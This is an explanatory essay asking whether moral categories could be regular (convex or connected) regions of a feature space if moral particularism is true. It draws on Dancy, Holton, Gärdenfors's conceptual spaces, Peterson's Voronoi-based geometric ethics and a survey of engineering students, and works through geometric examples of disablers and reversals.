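# Can moral categories be learned as regular regions if particularism is true?

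## What do particularists claim, and what is a region in a feature space?

Moral particularism is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on moral principles. Stronger versions deny that moral principles exist. The opposing view, moral generalism, is that moral truth or judgment does depend on principles, such as "keep your promises" or the utilitarian rule to bring about the most happiness. Aristotle, whom particularists often claim as a forerunner, wrote that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part". The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who began writing on the subject in the 1980s, has done the most to shape the modern debate.

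Some researchers in cognitive science and AI treat each thing to be classified as a point in a space, with its measured features as coordinates, and a category as a region of that space. Many of them expect these regions to be regular, in senses defined below. Whether a moral category could be a regular region if particularism is true, and whether anyone could learn it from examples, depends on what each side means by its terms.

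### Principles and their critics

A particularist may reject some kinds of principle and keep others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) separates standards, which explain why an act is right or wrong, from guides, which people can follow while they decide what to do. In investing, "buy low and sell high" is a standard because it explains what success consists of, but "have a diversified portfolio" is a better guide for someone choosing shares. Utilitarians mostly treat their principle as a standard and use rules of thumb for daily decisions. Kant seems to have meant the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, to be both a standard and a guide.

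In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy contrasts absolute with contributory principles. As an absolute principle, "lying is wrong" means that every lie is wrong, whatever else can be said for it. As a contributory principle, it means that being a lie always counts against an act, though another consideration, such as saving a life, may outweigh it. Dancy argues that a morality made only of absolute principles has no room for real conflict. If all acts of one type are wrong and all acts of another type are right, a single act of both types shows that one of the principles is false. Yet people often face good reasons on both sides.

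In 1930, W. D. Ross defended a view that is generalist about single considerations and particularist about the final verdict. He listed several "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, each of which always counts in favour of an act. But he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall when these duties conflict. Dancy also doubts the contributory principles, which are the ones about single considerations.

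Dancy's formulation of particularism has changed over the years. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, presents two versions. In the original version, morality has no substantive, exceptionless principles that can be stated in finite form, or at least we should not expect to find any. In the later version, moral thought and judgment do not depend on a suitable supply of principles, even if a few happen to be true. The later version is harder to refute, because a generalist who produces one or two exceptionless principles has not yet shown that moral thought needs them.

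Richard Holton defends a third version in his half of the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002). He takes particularism to be the thesis that no finite set of finite principles captures ethics. To capture ethics, a set of principles would have to yield the true verdict on any act, and no false ones, given a full description of the act in non-moral terms.

The word "finite" matters because nearly everyone in the debate accepts supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. Given supervenience, an infinite list could pair every possible act, fully described, with its correct verdict. Neither side counts such a list as a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

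Holton's view depends on the order of two quantifiers. Let X stand for a finite set of true principles and y for a true moral verdict. Holton rejects the generalist claim, ∃X ∀y, which says that there is one set from which every verdict follows, given the non-moral facts. Holton instead accepts ∀y ∃X, meaning that each verdict follows from some set, though different verdicts may need different sets. On this view, which Holton calls "principled particularism", people can justify each verdict by citing principles, but they can never finish listing the principles. Morality is then not codifiable, which in this report means that nobody could state it in a finite set of principles.

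### Reasons that depend on their circumstances

The most prominent argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the claim that what is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. Atomism is the opposing claim that a reason counts the same way in every case where it occurs. In a standard example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason against making it, or no reason either way, depending on the company and the occasion.

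Holism is a bolder claim than that some reasons outweigh others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a lie told in a bluffing game. An atomist and a holist can agree that the bluff is permissible but explain why differently. The atomist can say that the lie still counts against the bluff but is outweighed by the players' harmless pleasure. The holist can say that the lie does not count against the bluff at all, and may even count in its favour because it makes the game more exciting.

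Several kinds of circumstance can affect a reason without being reasons themselves:

- An enabler lets a consideration count as a reason. The humour of a remark is a reason to make it only if the audience will appreciate it, and the receptive audience is the enabler.
- A disabler stops a consideration from counting. If Anna borrows a book from Ben, that is normally a reason for her to return it to him. If Ben stole the book from a library, Dancy holds, her having borrowed it from him gives her no reason to return it to him.
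- An intensifier strengthens a reason, as an unduly sombre mood strengthens the case for a joke.
- An attenuator weakens a reason. Half the audience may have heard the joke before.
- A reversal turns a reason for an act into a reason against it. Pleasure normally counts in favour of what produces it, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, Dancy takes the boy's pleasure to count against the act.

Atomists can answer the stolen book case by saying that the full reason was that Anna borrowed from Ben a book he rightfully owned, and that this reason never changes direction. Dancy replies that this confuses two roles. When someone promises freely, the promise counts in favour of the promised act, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to do so. In 3:AM's interview *ethics without principles*, Dancy makes the same point about wrongness, saying that a circumstance may be necessary for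 some feature to make an act wrong "without itself counting against the action". He also suspects that adding conditions to the reason has no natural end. Berker doubts this in a handout, because it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases.

Philosophers also dispute how much holism a particularist needs. Full holism is the claim that any consideration that is a reason in one case could count differently in another, even if some never do. In his half of the symposium, Cullity defends a weaker position, on which some considerations switch between counting for and against an act, and others never do. Generalists add that even full holism would be compatible with principles, provided the changes follow a pattern.

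Dancy's case for holism rests partly on examples like these and partly on a comparison with other kinds of reasons. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who knows that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy thinks it would be odd if moral reasons alone followed a stricter logic. Berker is not persuaded that the premise about belief is as uncontroversial as Dancy supposes. Many epistemologists would deny that an appearance alone is the basic reason for the belief.

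### Cases as points and categories as regions

The geometric part of the question comes largely from the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. His *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004) describes a conceptual space as made up of "quality dimensions" such as temperature, weight or pitch. An object is a point, with one coordinate for each dimension. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, eight numbers fully describe a particle: three for position, one each for time and mass, and three for force. A concept is a region of the space. On the time dimension, the point "now" separates the regions "past" and "future".

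The more general term is feature space, a space in which each case is a point and each coordinate is a measured feature of the case. For a moral case, the features might include how much harm an act does, how much good it does, and whether the agent had promised to do it. Berker divides Dancy's picture of morality into three levels. At the bottom are the plain, non-moral facts about an act. Those facts give rise to reasons for and against the act, and the reasons together make it right or wrong. A feature space built from plain facts records the bottom level as coordinates and the top level as a label on each point, such as "wrong", but it leaves out the reasons in between. Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons* that particularists deny that anyone could give a finite account of either step, from facts to reasons or from reasons to verdict.

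Cullity points out that holists and atomists can agree about when a person has a reason and disagree only about what the reason consists of. In the stolen book case, the library's ownership of the book is a coordinate of the case whether it is part of the reason or merely a disabler. So if the two sides agree on the verdicts, they draw the same region.

Regions can be more or less regular, and three terms cover most of what follows.

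A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Cases of taking something without asking could be scored from 0 to 10 on two features, the loss to the owner and the need of the taker. If taking were wrong exactly when the loss exceeded the need, the boundary would be a diagonal line and the wrong cases would fill one side of it. With more features, a half-space is the set of points for which a weighted sum passes a threshold: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > c, where the x's are the features of the case, the w's are fixed weights and c is the threshold.

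A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Formally, if a and b are in the region, so is ta + (1 − t)b for every t from 0 to 1. Suppose criticism of a colleague is well judged when its bluntness is between 3 and 6 on a ten-point scale and it lasts between two and ten minutes. With bluntness and length as the two features, those cases form a rectangle, which is convex. The rectangle is not a half-space, because one can leave it by going too far in any direction. Gärdenfors gives an example from measurements of speech, where two frequencies are generally enough to identify a vowel. When researchers in 1961 plotted how Americans produced and recognized vowels, the examples of each vowel formed a convex region.

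A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path, straight or bent, that stays inside it. In the same example, badly judged criticism surrounds the rectangle on all sides. This region is connected because a path can go around the rectangle from any badly judged case to any other. It is not convex, because a five-minute mumble and a five-minute tirade are both badly judged, while a five-minute talk halfway between them is fine. A region can also be disconnected. Suppose the features are age and income, and passengers under 16 or over 65 are entitled to a reduced fare whatever their income. The region of entitled passengers then consists of two separate strips.

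Every half-space is convex, and every convex region is connected. The rectangle is convex but is not a half-space, and its surroundings are connected but not convex. All three terms make most sense when the features come in degrees. Nothing lies halfway between having promised and not having promised, so a straight line from a case with a promise to one without passes through points that describe no possible case. Gärdenfors allows dimensions that only sort things into classes, and requires only that "between" have a meaning on the dimensions that matter.

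### Four things that people call a moral category

Someone who asks whether moral categories are regular regions might have any of four different kinds of set in mind.

One kind of moral category is a verdict category, the set of cases that deserve the same overall moral verdict, such as "wrong". The particularist arguments bear most directly on verdict categories.

Another is the set of cases that fall under a thick concept, such as cruelty or honesty, which both describes an act and evaluates it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Roger Crisp's view that dishonesty always counts against an act, even if lying does not. Dancy rejects this invariance, arguing that it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow but that this is no reason to do it. On either view, an act can be cruel to some degree without being wrong overall.

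A third is the set of cases to which one principle applies. A principle about promises applies wherever someone has made a promise, whether or not they ought to keep it and whether or not they do.

The last is a broad moral concern, such as fairness or security. Researchers who analyse text with computers often study such concerns. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes one of their tools, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which assigns words to broad moral dimensions. A text can fall under fairness because it praises a fair decision or complains of an unfair one, so the category groups cases by topic without settling whether they are right or wrong.

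Evidence about one of these kinds may not apply to another. Suppose researchers found that cases in which fairness is at stake form a convex region. Fair and unfair acts would both lie inside it, and the boundary between them could still be arbitrarily irregular. Combining regular regions can also produce an irregular one. If an act were wrong whenever it was either cruel or dishonest, and both of those regions were convex, the region of wrong acts could still be non-convex or split into two separate pieces.

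### Shape, codifiability and learnability

The three properties in dispute are also easy to confuse. A category has a regular shape if its region is convex, or at least connected. It is codifiable if a finite set of principles states which cases belong to it. It is learnable if a learner who has seen a finite number of labelled cases can classify new ones with few errors.

The reduced fare is codifiable but has no regular shape, since one short sentence defines two separate strips. A category can also have a regular shape without being codifiable. A half-space is a simple shape, but its threshold can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than finite sentences to define them. Most half-spaces therefore have no exact finite statement, though a learner can locate the boundary as closely as needed from enough well-placed examples.

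A codifiable category is not necessarily easy to learn, either. A cipher may follow a short rule that a reader fails to discover from thousands of enciphered letters. Holton compares ethics with arithmetic to address the converse, whether an uncodifiable category can be learned. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet few people conclude that arithmetic is unlearnable. Holton grants that the comparison needs more work before it can support a claim about ethics, but it does show that a subject is not automatically unlearnable because no finite set of principles captures it.

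## Why might moral categories be expected to form convex regions?

The expectation comes from Gärdenfors's general theory of concepts. He distinguishes natural concepts, the kind that simple words such as "red" usually express, from arbitrary ways of grouping things. He proposes that every natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space, though he allows that convexity may not be enough to make a concept natural.

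Grue, a concept invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, fails the condition. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. A green thing long before the date and a blue thing long after it are both grue, but a turquoise thing on the date, halfway between them in colour and time, is not. Ordinary colour words seem to meet the condition. Languages divide the colour circle in different places, but apparently always into convex regions, and Gärdenfors finds strong support for this in Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study of colour terms. Because they concentrated on basic colour terms, he offers the claim about all colour words as a conjecture.

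### Learning and communication

Convex concepts should be quick to learn. Someone who knows that two shades are red can infer that the shades between them are red without having seen them. In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) describe how a child might learn animal words this way. The child remembers a few prototypes, or typical members of the category, instead of memorizing a definition of "bird". A penguin then counts as a bird because it is more like a crow than like a typical fish.

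A learner of this kind must already have some sense of which things are alike. Gärdenfors follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in holding that part of this sense is innate, because a creature to which everything seemed equally similar could never form a habit. Children then add dimensions as they grow. For example, they confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container until about the age of five. Someone learning morality might likewise need to acquire a dimension such as consent before they could learn from examples in which consent makes the moral difference.

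Convexity may also help speakers understand each other. In *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013) argue that if concepts are convex, people can generally agree on a joint meaning even if they start with different mental representations. Their argument uses fixed points, which are points that a movement leaves in place. If someone drops a map of a park on the ground inside the park, one point on the map lies exactly on the place it represents. More generally, any continuous way of moving the points of a closed, bounded convex region within that region has at least one fixed point. When two speakers repeatedly adjust their interpretations of a word to each other, a fixed point is an interpretation that further adjustment doesn't change, so they can settle on it.

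A ring has no guaranteed fixed point, since rotating it moves every point. But any region that could be stretched or squeezed into a solid ball without tearing or gluing does have one, even if the region is not convex. The argument from communication therefore supports regions that are in one piece and have no holes, and gives weaker support to convexity.

Gerhard Jäger argues that the cultural evolution of language favours convex meanings. In *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, Strößner accepts this argument for properties within a single domain, such as colours, but points out that it does not carry over easily to most nouns. An apple, for example, has a colour, a shape and a taste, which belong to different domains. The same difficulty seems to apply to moral categories, because whether an act is wrong can depend on how much it hurts, who agreed to it and what the agent intended,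 and these have no obvious common scale.

### From prototypes to convex cells

Gärdenfors's most precise reason for expecting convexity starts from prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators found that people judge some members of a category to be more representative than others. For example, they judge robins to be better examples of birds than penguins are. A convex region has more and less central points, so Gärdenfors thinks we should expect such effects if concepts are convex. He also argues in the other direction, that if each thing belongs to the category of its nearest prototype, the categories will be convex.

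The proof is short. Let p and q be the prototypes of two categories and x a new case, each written as a list of coordinates. On the ordinary straight-line or Euclidean distance, x is nearer to p than to q when

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2p·x + |p|² < |x|² − 2q·x + |q|²

where p·x means that one multiplies the matching coordinates of p and x and adds up the results. The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

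2(q − p)·x < |q|² − |p|²

Since the prototypes are fixed, the left side is a weighted sum of the features of x and the right side is a constant. The cases nearer to p than to q therefore form a half-space. For example, if p is at (1, 1) and q is at (5, 3), the condition simplifies to 2x₁ + x₂ < 8, and the boundary is a straight line that crosses the segment between the prototypes at its midpoint and at a right angle.

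If there are more than two prototypes, each prototype other than p defines one half-space, and the cell around p contains the cases that lie in all of these half-spaces. Half-spaces are convex, so the line between any two cases in the cell stays inside every half-space, and hence inside the cell. This result holds for any number of features and prototypes. Mathematicians call the resulting division of the space a Voronoi tessellation.

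### When the cells are not convex

The step in which |x|² cancels works only with straight-line distance. City-block distance, which adds up the differences on each feature, is a common alternative. Psychologists tend to find that it fits people's similarity judgments better when the features are separable, meaning that people can judge each one without the others. The hue and brightness of a colour are hard to judge separately, but people can consider how harmful an act was without considering whether anyone had promised to do it. So city-block distance may well suit many moral features.

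Suppose two features run from 0 to 10, and the prototypes are p at (0, 0) and q at (8, 4). By city-block distance, a case at (5, 0) is 5 from p and 7 from q, so it belongs with p. A case at (1, 8) is 9 from p and 11 from q, so it belongs with p too. But the case halfway between them, at (3, 4), is 7 from p and only 5 from q, so it belongs with q, and the cell around p is not convex.

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, treats both distances as members of one family:

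d(a, b) = (|a₁ − b₁|ʳ + … + |aₙ − bₙ|ʳ)^(1/r)

Setting r to 1 gives city-block distance and setting it to 2 gives straight-line distance. When Hernández-Conde drew the cells around four prototypes for several values of r, only those for r = 2 were convex. The best-fitting value in a 1972 experiment he cites was 1.7, and although that is close to 2, his drawing for 1.7 has bent boundaries.

Unequal weights can make a category non-convex even when distance is measured in a straight line. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but very few foxes, and who is therefore more ready to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. He models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples of that category the person has seen. For someone who has seen one fox, the distance to the fox prototype doubles, while the distance to the dog prototype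 hardly changes. Suppose the dog prototype is at 0 on a line and the fox prototype is at 3. An animal at 5 is classed as a fox, because its weighted distance is 4 from the fox prototype and about 5 from the dog prototype. An animal at 7 is classed as a dog, because the weighted distances are 8 and about 7. The dog category is therefore not convex, since it includes points on both sides of the foxes.

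A category with several prototypes can also split. In the earlier example of criticizing a colleague, a mumble and a tirade are both prototypes of badly judged criticism. If their bluntness is 0 and 10, and the prototype of well-judged criticism has a bluntness of 5, the nearest-prototype rule puts everything below 2.5 and everything above 7.5 in the badly judged category. Each prototype's cell is convex, but the category is in two pieces. With enough prototypes, the rule can approximate a region of almost any shape. So it predicts convex categories only if each category has one prototype, or if the cells of its prototypes together form a convex region.

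A verdict category such as wrongness has several prototypes, whereas a category such as robin may have only one. Lying for profit, breaking a promise and hitting a stranger are all typical ways of acting wrongly, and prototype theory does not require their cells to be neighbours.

### Hernández-Conde's critique and the reply

Hernández-Conde argues that none of Gärdenfors's reasons establishes that concepts must be convex. The evidence about colours and vowels concerns perception, and other domains may be different. Jäger's evolutionary model assumes straight-line distance, so it could only have produced convex categories. Storing a few prototypes saves memory, but it saves just as much when the resulting regions are not convex.

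He also proves that prototypes support a weaker condition than convexity. A region is star-shaped if it has at least one point, a centre, from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. A five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex, because the line between two of its tips passes outside it. Suppose p is the nearest prototype to a case x, and let a be any case on the line between them. If another prototype q were nearer to a than p is, the route from x through a to q would be shorter than the line from x to p. Then q would be nearer to x than p is, which contradicts the assumption. The whole line therefore stays in p's region, so p is a centre. The proof works for every distance in the family above with r of at least 1, but not for weighted distances, as the dogs on the far side of the foxes show.

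His other objections concern particular concepts. Apples are red or green, and since orange lies between red and green, the colours of apples do not form a convex region. Swans are black or white but no shade in between, so their colours do not even form a connected region.

Gärdenfors replies in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that he never claimed convexity was mandatory. If the theory guaranteed it, convexity would have "no empirical content". He concedes that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions and that distance measures other than straight-line distance can produce bent cells. He says experiments must decide whether people's concepts have such shapes, and he knows of no psychological data that support the weighting by number of examples. He adds that convexity does not depend on prototypes. Nobody has a prototype of length, but "long"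 and "short" still pick out convex regions of that dimension.

He answers the swan example by denying that colour is part of what makes something a swan. When European explorers found black birds in Australia that were otherwise like swans, they called them swans, and they would have done the same with yellow ones. The region of swans therefore includes every colour. The same answer would work for apples.

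This is a reasonable defence of a scientific hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Gärdenfors saves the convexity of "swan" by choosing which dimensions matter, and that choice can always be made after seeing the counterexample. He admits that his prediction about the shapes of apples is not directly testable until someone specifies the structure of the space of shapes. Nobody has specified an agreed space for morality either. He published the reply in 2019 under a bolder title, *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, but most of the evidence for the law still comes from perception.

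### Peterson's geometric ethics

Gärdenfors did not apply his theory to ethics. The philosopher Martin Peterson did so in his book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), which proposes five principles for judging new and existing technologies:

- Cost-benefit: an intervention is right only if its net benefit to everyone affected is greater than that of every alternative.
- Precautionary: it is right only if people take reasonable precautions against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
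- Sustainability: it is right only if it does not seriously deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term.
- Autonomy: it is right only if it leaves the people affected no less free, independent or able to govern themselves.
- Fairness: it is right only if it does not lead to unfair inequalities among them.

Peterson's method begins with paradigm cases, in which there is little or no doubt about what people ought to do and why. The user identifies the principle that best explains the verdict in each one. The user then judges how morally similar all the cases are to one another, including the doubtful ones, and divides the resulting space into Voronoi cells around the paradigms. A new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest. Peterson justifies this by appealing to Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike.

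Brendan Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, explains how Peterson finds a paradigm for a moral principle. Sometimes there is a direct reason to think that a case is the most typical one for the principle. Peterson thinks this is true of China's internet censorship and the autonomy principle. Otherwise, he takes the average position of several cases that the principle clearly covers.

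Shea contrasts this method with the usual approach in medical ethics, where doctors weigh several principles against each other. Peterson thinks that ideally exactly one principle should decide each case and the others should have no weight. But some principles have more than one paradigm, and their regions can then overlap. Peterson says that an act in the overlap is right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

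Peterson is not a particularist, but his principles work in a way that a holist would recognize. Ross held that a broken promise always counts against an act, whereas on Peterson's view an unfair inequality can decide one case, in the fairness region, and count for nothing in another, in the cost-benefit region. A consideration's contribution depends on the rest of the case, following a rule that one could write down given the space and the paradigms. A particularist would ask where the space comes from, since its user has to judge how morally similar two cases are, and for a particularist that ability may simply be moral judgment.

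Peterson has also recommended the method for AI value alignment, the problem of building autonomous systems whose values match people's. Engineers would represent moral principles as cells of similar choice situations. They would not have to specify in advance a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, or settle which ethical theory is correct. In 2023 he and Gärdenfors proposed ways of measuring how closely an AI system's values match people's, again by treating values as regions in a similarity space. Whether neural networks contain convex moral regions is a separate question. Comparing regions can show whether a system groups cases as people do, but two parties who agree that a case calls for precaution may still disagree about which precautions are reasonable.

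### Objections to the geometric method

In a 2017 review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette objects that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person may compare them for fairness and another for the risk of catastrophe. Averaging their answers would be unjustified because they measure different things. Peterson defends leaving the respect unspecified by arguing that people may be unable to compare cases accurately along dimensions fixed in advance, and that researchers can look for the dimensions afterwards. Shrader-Frechette answers that if people cannot judge similarity in a specified respect, there is little reason to trust their judgments of similarity in an unspecified one.

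She also complains that Peterson's case descriptions, of 100 to 200 words, leave out most of the morally relevant facts. His description of a case about greenhouse gases mentions only sustainability. It does not say that poor countries will suffer most from emissions that rich countries mostly caused, which might have led people to choose the fairness principle. The description may therefore have determined the answer. However, Shea reports that only 41% of the professional philosophers in Peterson's study applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson regards as a paradigm for it. The description evidently did not settle the matter for them, but a case that most experts place under other principles is a poor basis for defining the sustainability principle's cell.

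In a 2018 review, Gert-Jan Lokhorst also asks in what respect cases are similar, and he questions the number of principles. Peterson says that his five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient for the ethics of technology. But any set of points divides a space into Voronoi cells, so four or six principles would have divided it equally well. The division is therefore no evidence that the principles are the right ones. Lokhorst thinks they look like a list of topics currently fashionable in engineering ethics.

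Shea doubts that the method removes the need for weighing, because in real cases people who stop arguing about how much fairness matters argue instead about which paradigm is nearest, or about what "fair" means in that part of the space. Shrader-Frechette makes the related point that the principles themselves contain words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair", so someone who knows which principle applies may still have most of the moral thinking to do.

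### A test with engineering students

Verheyen and Peterson collected new data to try to answer the objection about similarity. They recruited 475 students from an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University and kept the answers of 392, after removing those who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or admitted making too little effort. Each student read ten cases, two for each of Peterson's principles. They chose the two cases for each principle to have little in common on the surface. For autonomy, they paired internet censorship in China with a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking.

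The students chose the principle that should apply to each case, with "none" as an option, and rated the moral similarity of each of the 45 pairs of cases on a seven-point scale. The 173 students in Survey A chose principles first, while the 219 in Survey B rated similarity before they had seen the principles.

For all ten cases, the most popular principle was the intended one, though by very different margins.

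| Intended principle | Case | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Safety improvements in cars | 58% | 68% |
| Cost-benefit | The cost of carbon emissions | 46% | 55% |
| Precautionary | The *Challenger* disaster | 86% | 82% |
| Precautionary | A solvent that may cause cancer | 86% | 79% |
| Sustainability | A water project in Florida | 75% | 76% |
| Sustainability | Biofuels for transport | 73% | 76% |
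| Autonomy | Internet censorship in China | 83% | 81% |
| Autonomy | The fracking law | 69% | 78% |
| Fairness | Rural broadband in North Dakota | 65% | 66% |
| Fairness | Residents near a rocket launchpad | 62% | 59% |

To build the space, Verheyen and Peterson averaged the similarity ratings and used multidimensional scaling, a technique that places the cases as points so that the distances between them match the ratings as well as possible. The mismatch is called stress, and zero is a perfect fit. In two dimensions, stress was .155 for Survey A and .167 for Survey B, just below the cut-off of .174 that the researchers used for ruling out chance. Random data averaged .235. In three dimensions, stress was .088 for both surveys, just below the cut-off of .092, and random data averaged .140. The data also passed a test comparing the real ratings with shuffled ones.

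The two cases for each principle lay close together in three dimensions, but the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped in two. The clustering is a real finding, because ten cases can be paired in 945 ways and the students who rated similarity before seeing any principles still produced the intended pairing on average. If people's ideas of moral similarity had nothing in common, as Shrader-Frechette feared, the averages should have looked much more like noise.

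Individual students agreed far less. The average correlation between two students' similarity ratings was only .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B, and only 9% of the students assigned all ten cases to the intended principles. Verheyen and Peterson put the reliability of the averaged ratings at .99, which is compatible with this disagreement because averaging many people's ratings cancels out their differences. By the standard formula, averaging the ratings of 173 people who correlate at .29 gives a reliability of about .99. The shared map therefore describes the group's average ratings, and few individual students would have produced the same map. When the researchers used random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the resulting maps failed at least one of the tests for chance.

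The map also depended on having two cases for each principle. In both surveys, most of the 32 possible sets of five with one case per principle failed the test against shuffled ratings. A set of five cases has only ten comparisons, so some failures may reflect a lack of data. But Verheyen and Peterson conclude that the structure is "mostly local" and comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases in each pair. The longer distances, between cases for different principles, fit the ratings less well. This is a problem for using the map on new cases, because a case far from every paradigm can be placed only by its longer distances.

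Even a perfect map of this kind would show only which principle applies to a case, not which acts are wrong. The researchers never asked the students whether any act was right or wrong. One of the fairness cases is about whether it would be right to subsidize rural broadband, and the other is about whether a rocket company may leave residents near its launchpad uncompensated. Many people would answer yes to the first and no to the second, yet the two cases are close together on the map. Verheyen and Peterson grant that their account does not capture how conflicting duties are balanced, which Ross described and which particularists have the most to say about.

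The study was also a very weak test of convexity, because it had only two cases for each principle. The smallest convex region containing two points is the line segment between them, so five separate convex regions will fit the ten cases unless two of the five segments cross. In three dimensions, two segments almost never cross, so five convex regions would almost certainly have fitted the cases even if Verheyen and Peterson had paired them at random. If one principle had three cases, the prediction could fail, because another principle's segment might pass through the triangle formed by those three cases. A more direct test would be to find a case that people place between two fairness cases and ask them whether fairness should decide it.

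## What happens to the region when a reason can change sides?

Holism bears more directly on verdict categories than on Peterson's cells, because disablers, intensifiers and reversals all help determine whether an act is wrong. Each affects the category's shape differently, which a few numbers can show, starting with a morality that has none of them.

### Reasons with fixed weights

Suppose that harm always counts against an act with a weight of 2, that benefit always counts in its favour with a weight of 1, and that an act is wrong when the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. The wrong acts are then those for which 2 × harm − benefit > 0. The boundary between wrong and permissible acts is flat, so each category fills a half-space and is convex.

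Atomism alone does not guarantee this, because it fixes the direction of a reason but lets its weight vary. Ross thought that no general rules settle how stringent one duty is compared with another. Berker takes this to mean that a reason's weight changes with the circumstances. If harm weighs more in some circumstances than in others, the boundary can bend.

Fixed weights may not be enough either, because a verdict often depends on the alternatives. Berker describes a utilitarian who counts an act as right only if no available act would produce a higher total of pleasure minus pain. Suppose a donor can give to one of three charities, and the coordinates of a case are the amounts of good that the three gifts would do. Giving to the first charity, which would do 6 units of good, is wrong whether the other two gifts would do 9 and 1 or 1 and 9. Halfway between these cases, the others would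 do 5 each, and giving to the first is right. The wrong choices therefore do not form a convex region, although this utilitarian is a thorough atomist. If the utilitarian required only that a gift do at least some fixed amount of good, the boundary would be flat again.

### Disablers and intensifiers

Suppose harm and consent are each scored from 0 to 1, and an act is wrong if its harm is above 0.5 and the consent of the person harmed is below 0.5. Consent is a disabler, since enough of it stops the harm from counting against the act. The wrong acts form a convex rectangle, and the permissible acts form an L-shape around it that isn't convex. For example, a painful operation with harm 0.9 and consent 0.6 and a mild prank with harm 0.4 and consent 0.1 are both permissible, but an act halfway between them, with harm 0.65 and consent 0.35, is wrong.

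A disabler can leave both categories convex. If acts were wrong exactly when harm exceeded consent, the boundary would be a diagonal line and both categories would be half-spaces, which are convex. A holist could still say that consent disables the harm it covers, while an atomist would say that consent outweighs that harm.

The wrong acts still form a convex region when more disablers are added. If self-defence also stopped harm from counting, a wrong act would need a self-defence score below 0.5 as well. Each such condition limits the wrong acts to a half-space, and any intersection of half-spaces is convex, even if there are infinitely many. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, discusses the particularist worry that nobody could state all the disablers of a reason in finite terms. If that worry is justified, wrongness might be convex even though it can't be codified.

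When a disabler can itself be disabled, the wrong acts can also stop forming a convex region. Consent does not excuse a harm if the agent obtained it by fraud, so suppose that a harmful act is wrong if consent is below 0.5 or fraud is above 0.5. Take two acts with harm 0.9. One has consent 0.2 and fraud 0.1, and is wrong for lack of consent. The other has consent 0.9 and fraud 0.8, and is wrong because of the fraud. Halfway between them, consent is 0.55 and fraud is 0.45, so the act is permissible. The region of wrong acts is therefore not convex, and the region of permissible acts was already not convex before fraud was added.

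An intensifier curves the boundary between permissible and wrong acts. For example, harm and malice might each be scored from 0 to 5, with an act counted as wrong if harm × malice is greater than 1. Malice then does not make a harmless act wrong, but it makes a given harm count for more. An act with harm 4 and malice 0.2 is permissible, as is one with harm 0.2 and malice 4, because both products are 0.8. The act halfway between them scores 2.1 on both, so its product is 4.41 and it is wrong. The permissible region is therefore not convex. The wrong region is convex because it lies above the curve malice = 1/harm, which runs below the straight line between any two of its points.

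### When a category stays in one piece

None of these rules about harm breaks a category into separate pieces, because under all of them more harm, malice or fraud never makes a wrong act permissible, and more consent never makes a permissible act wrong. If we take any wrong act and gradually raise its harm, malice and fraud to their maximum while lowering consent to zero, every case along the way is also wrong. Any two wrong cases are therefore connected by a path through the worst possible case. By the same argument in reverse, any two permissible cases are connected through the most innocent one.

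The argument assumes that the features come in degrees and can occur in any combination. Under these assumptions, a category can split into separate pieces only if some feature's effect on the verdict changes direction. Criticism of a colleague was an example, because more bluntness improves mumbled criticism but makes a tirade worse.

### The stolen book

The same thing happens with the book that Anna borrowed from Ben. Returning it to him is right if he owned it and wrong if he stole it from the library. The first coordinate is 1 if Ben stole the book and 0 if he did not. The second is 1 if Anna returns it to him and 0 if she keeps it.

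| Case | Coordinates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ben owned it, Anna returns it | (0, 1) | Right |
| Ben stole it, Anna withholds it | (1, 0) | Right |
| Ben owned it, Anna withholds it | (0, 0) | Wrong |
| Ben stole it, Anna returns it | (1, 1) | Wrong |

The two right cases and the two wrong cases have the same midpoint, (½, ½). If both categories were convex, that point would be both right and wrong, so at least one category is not convex.

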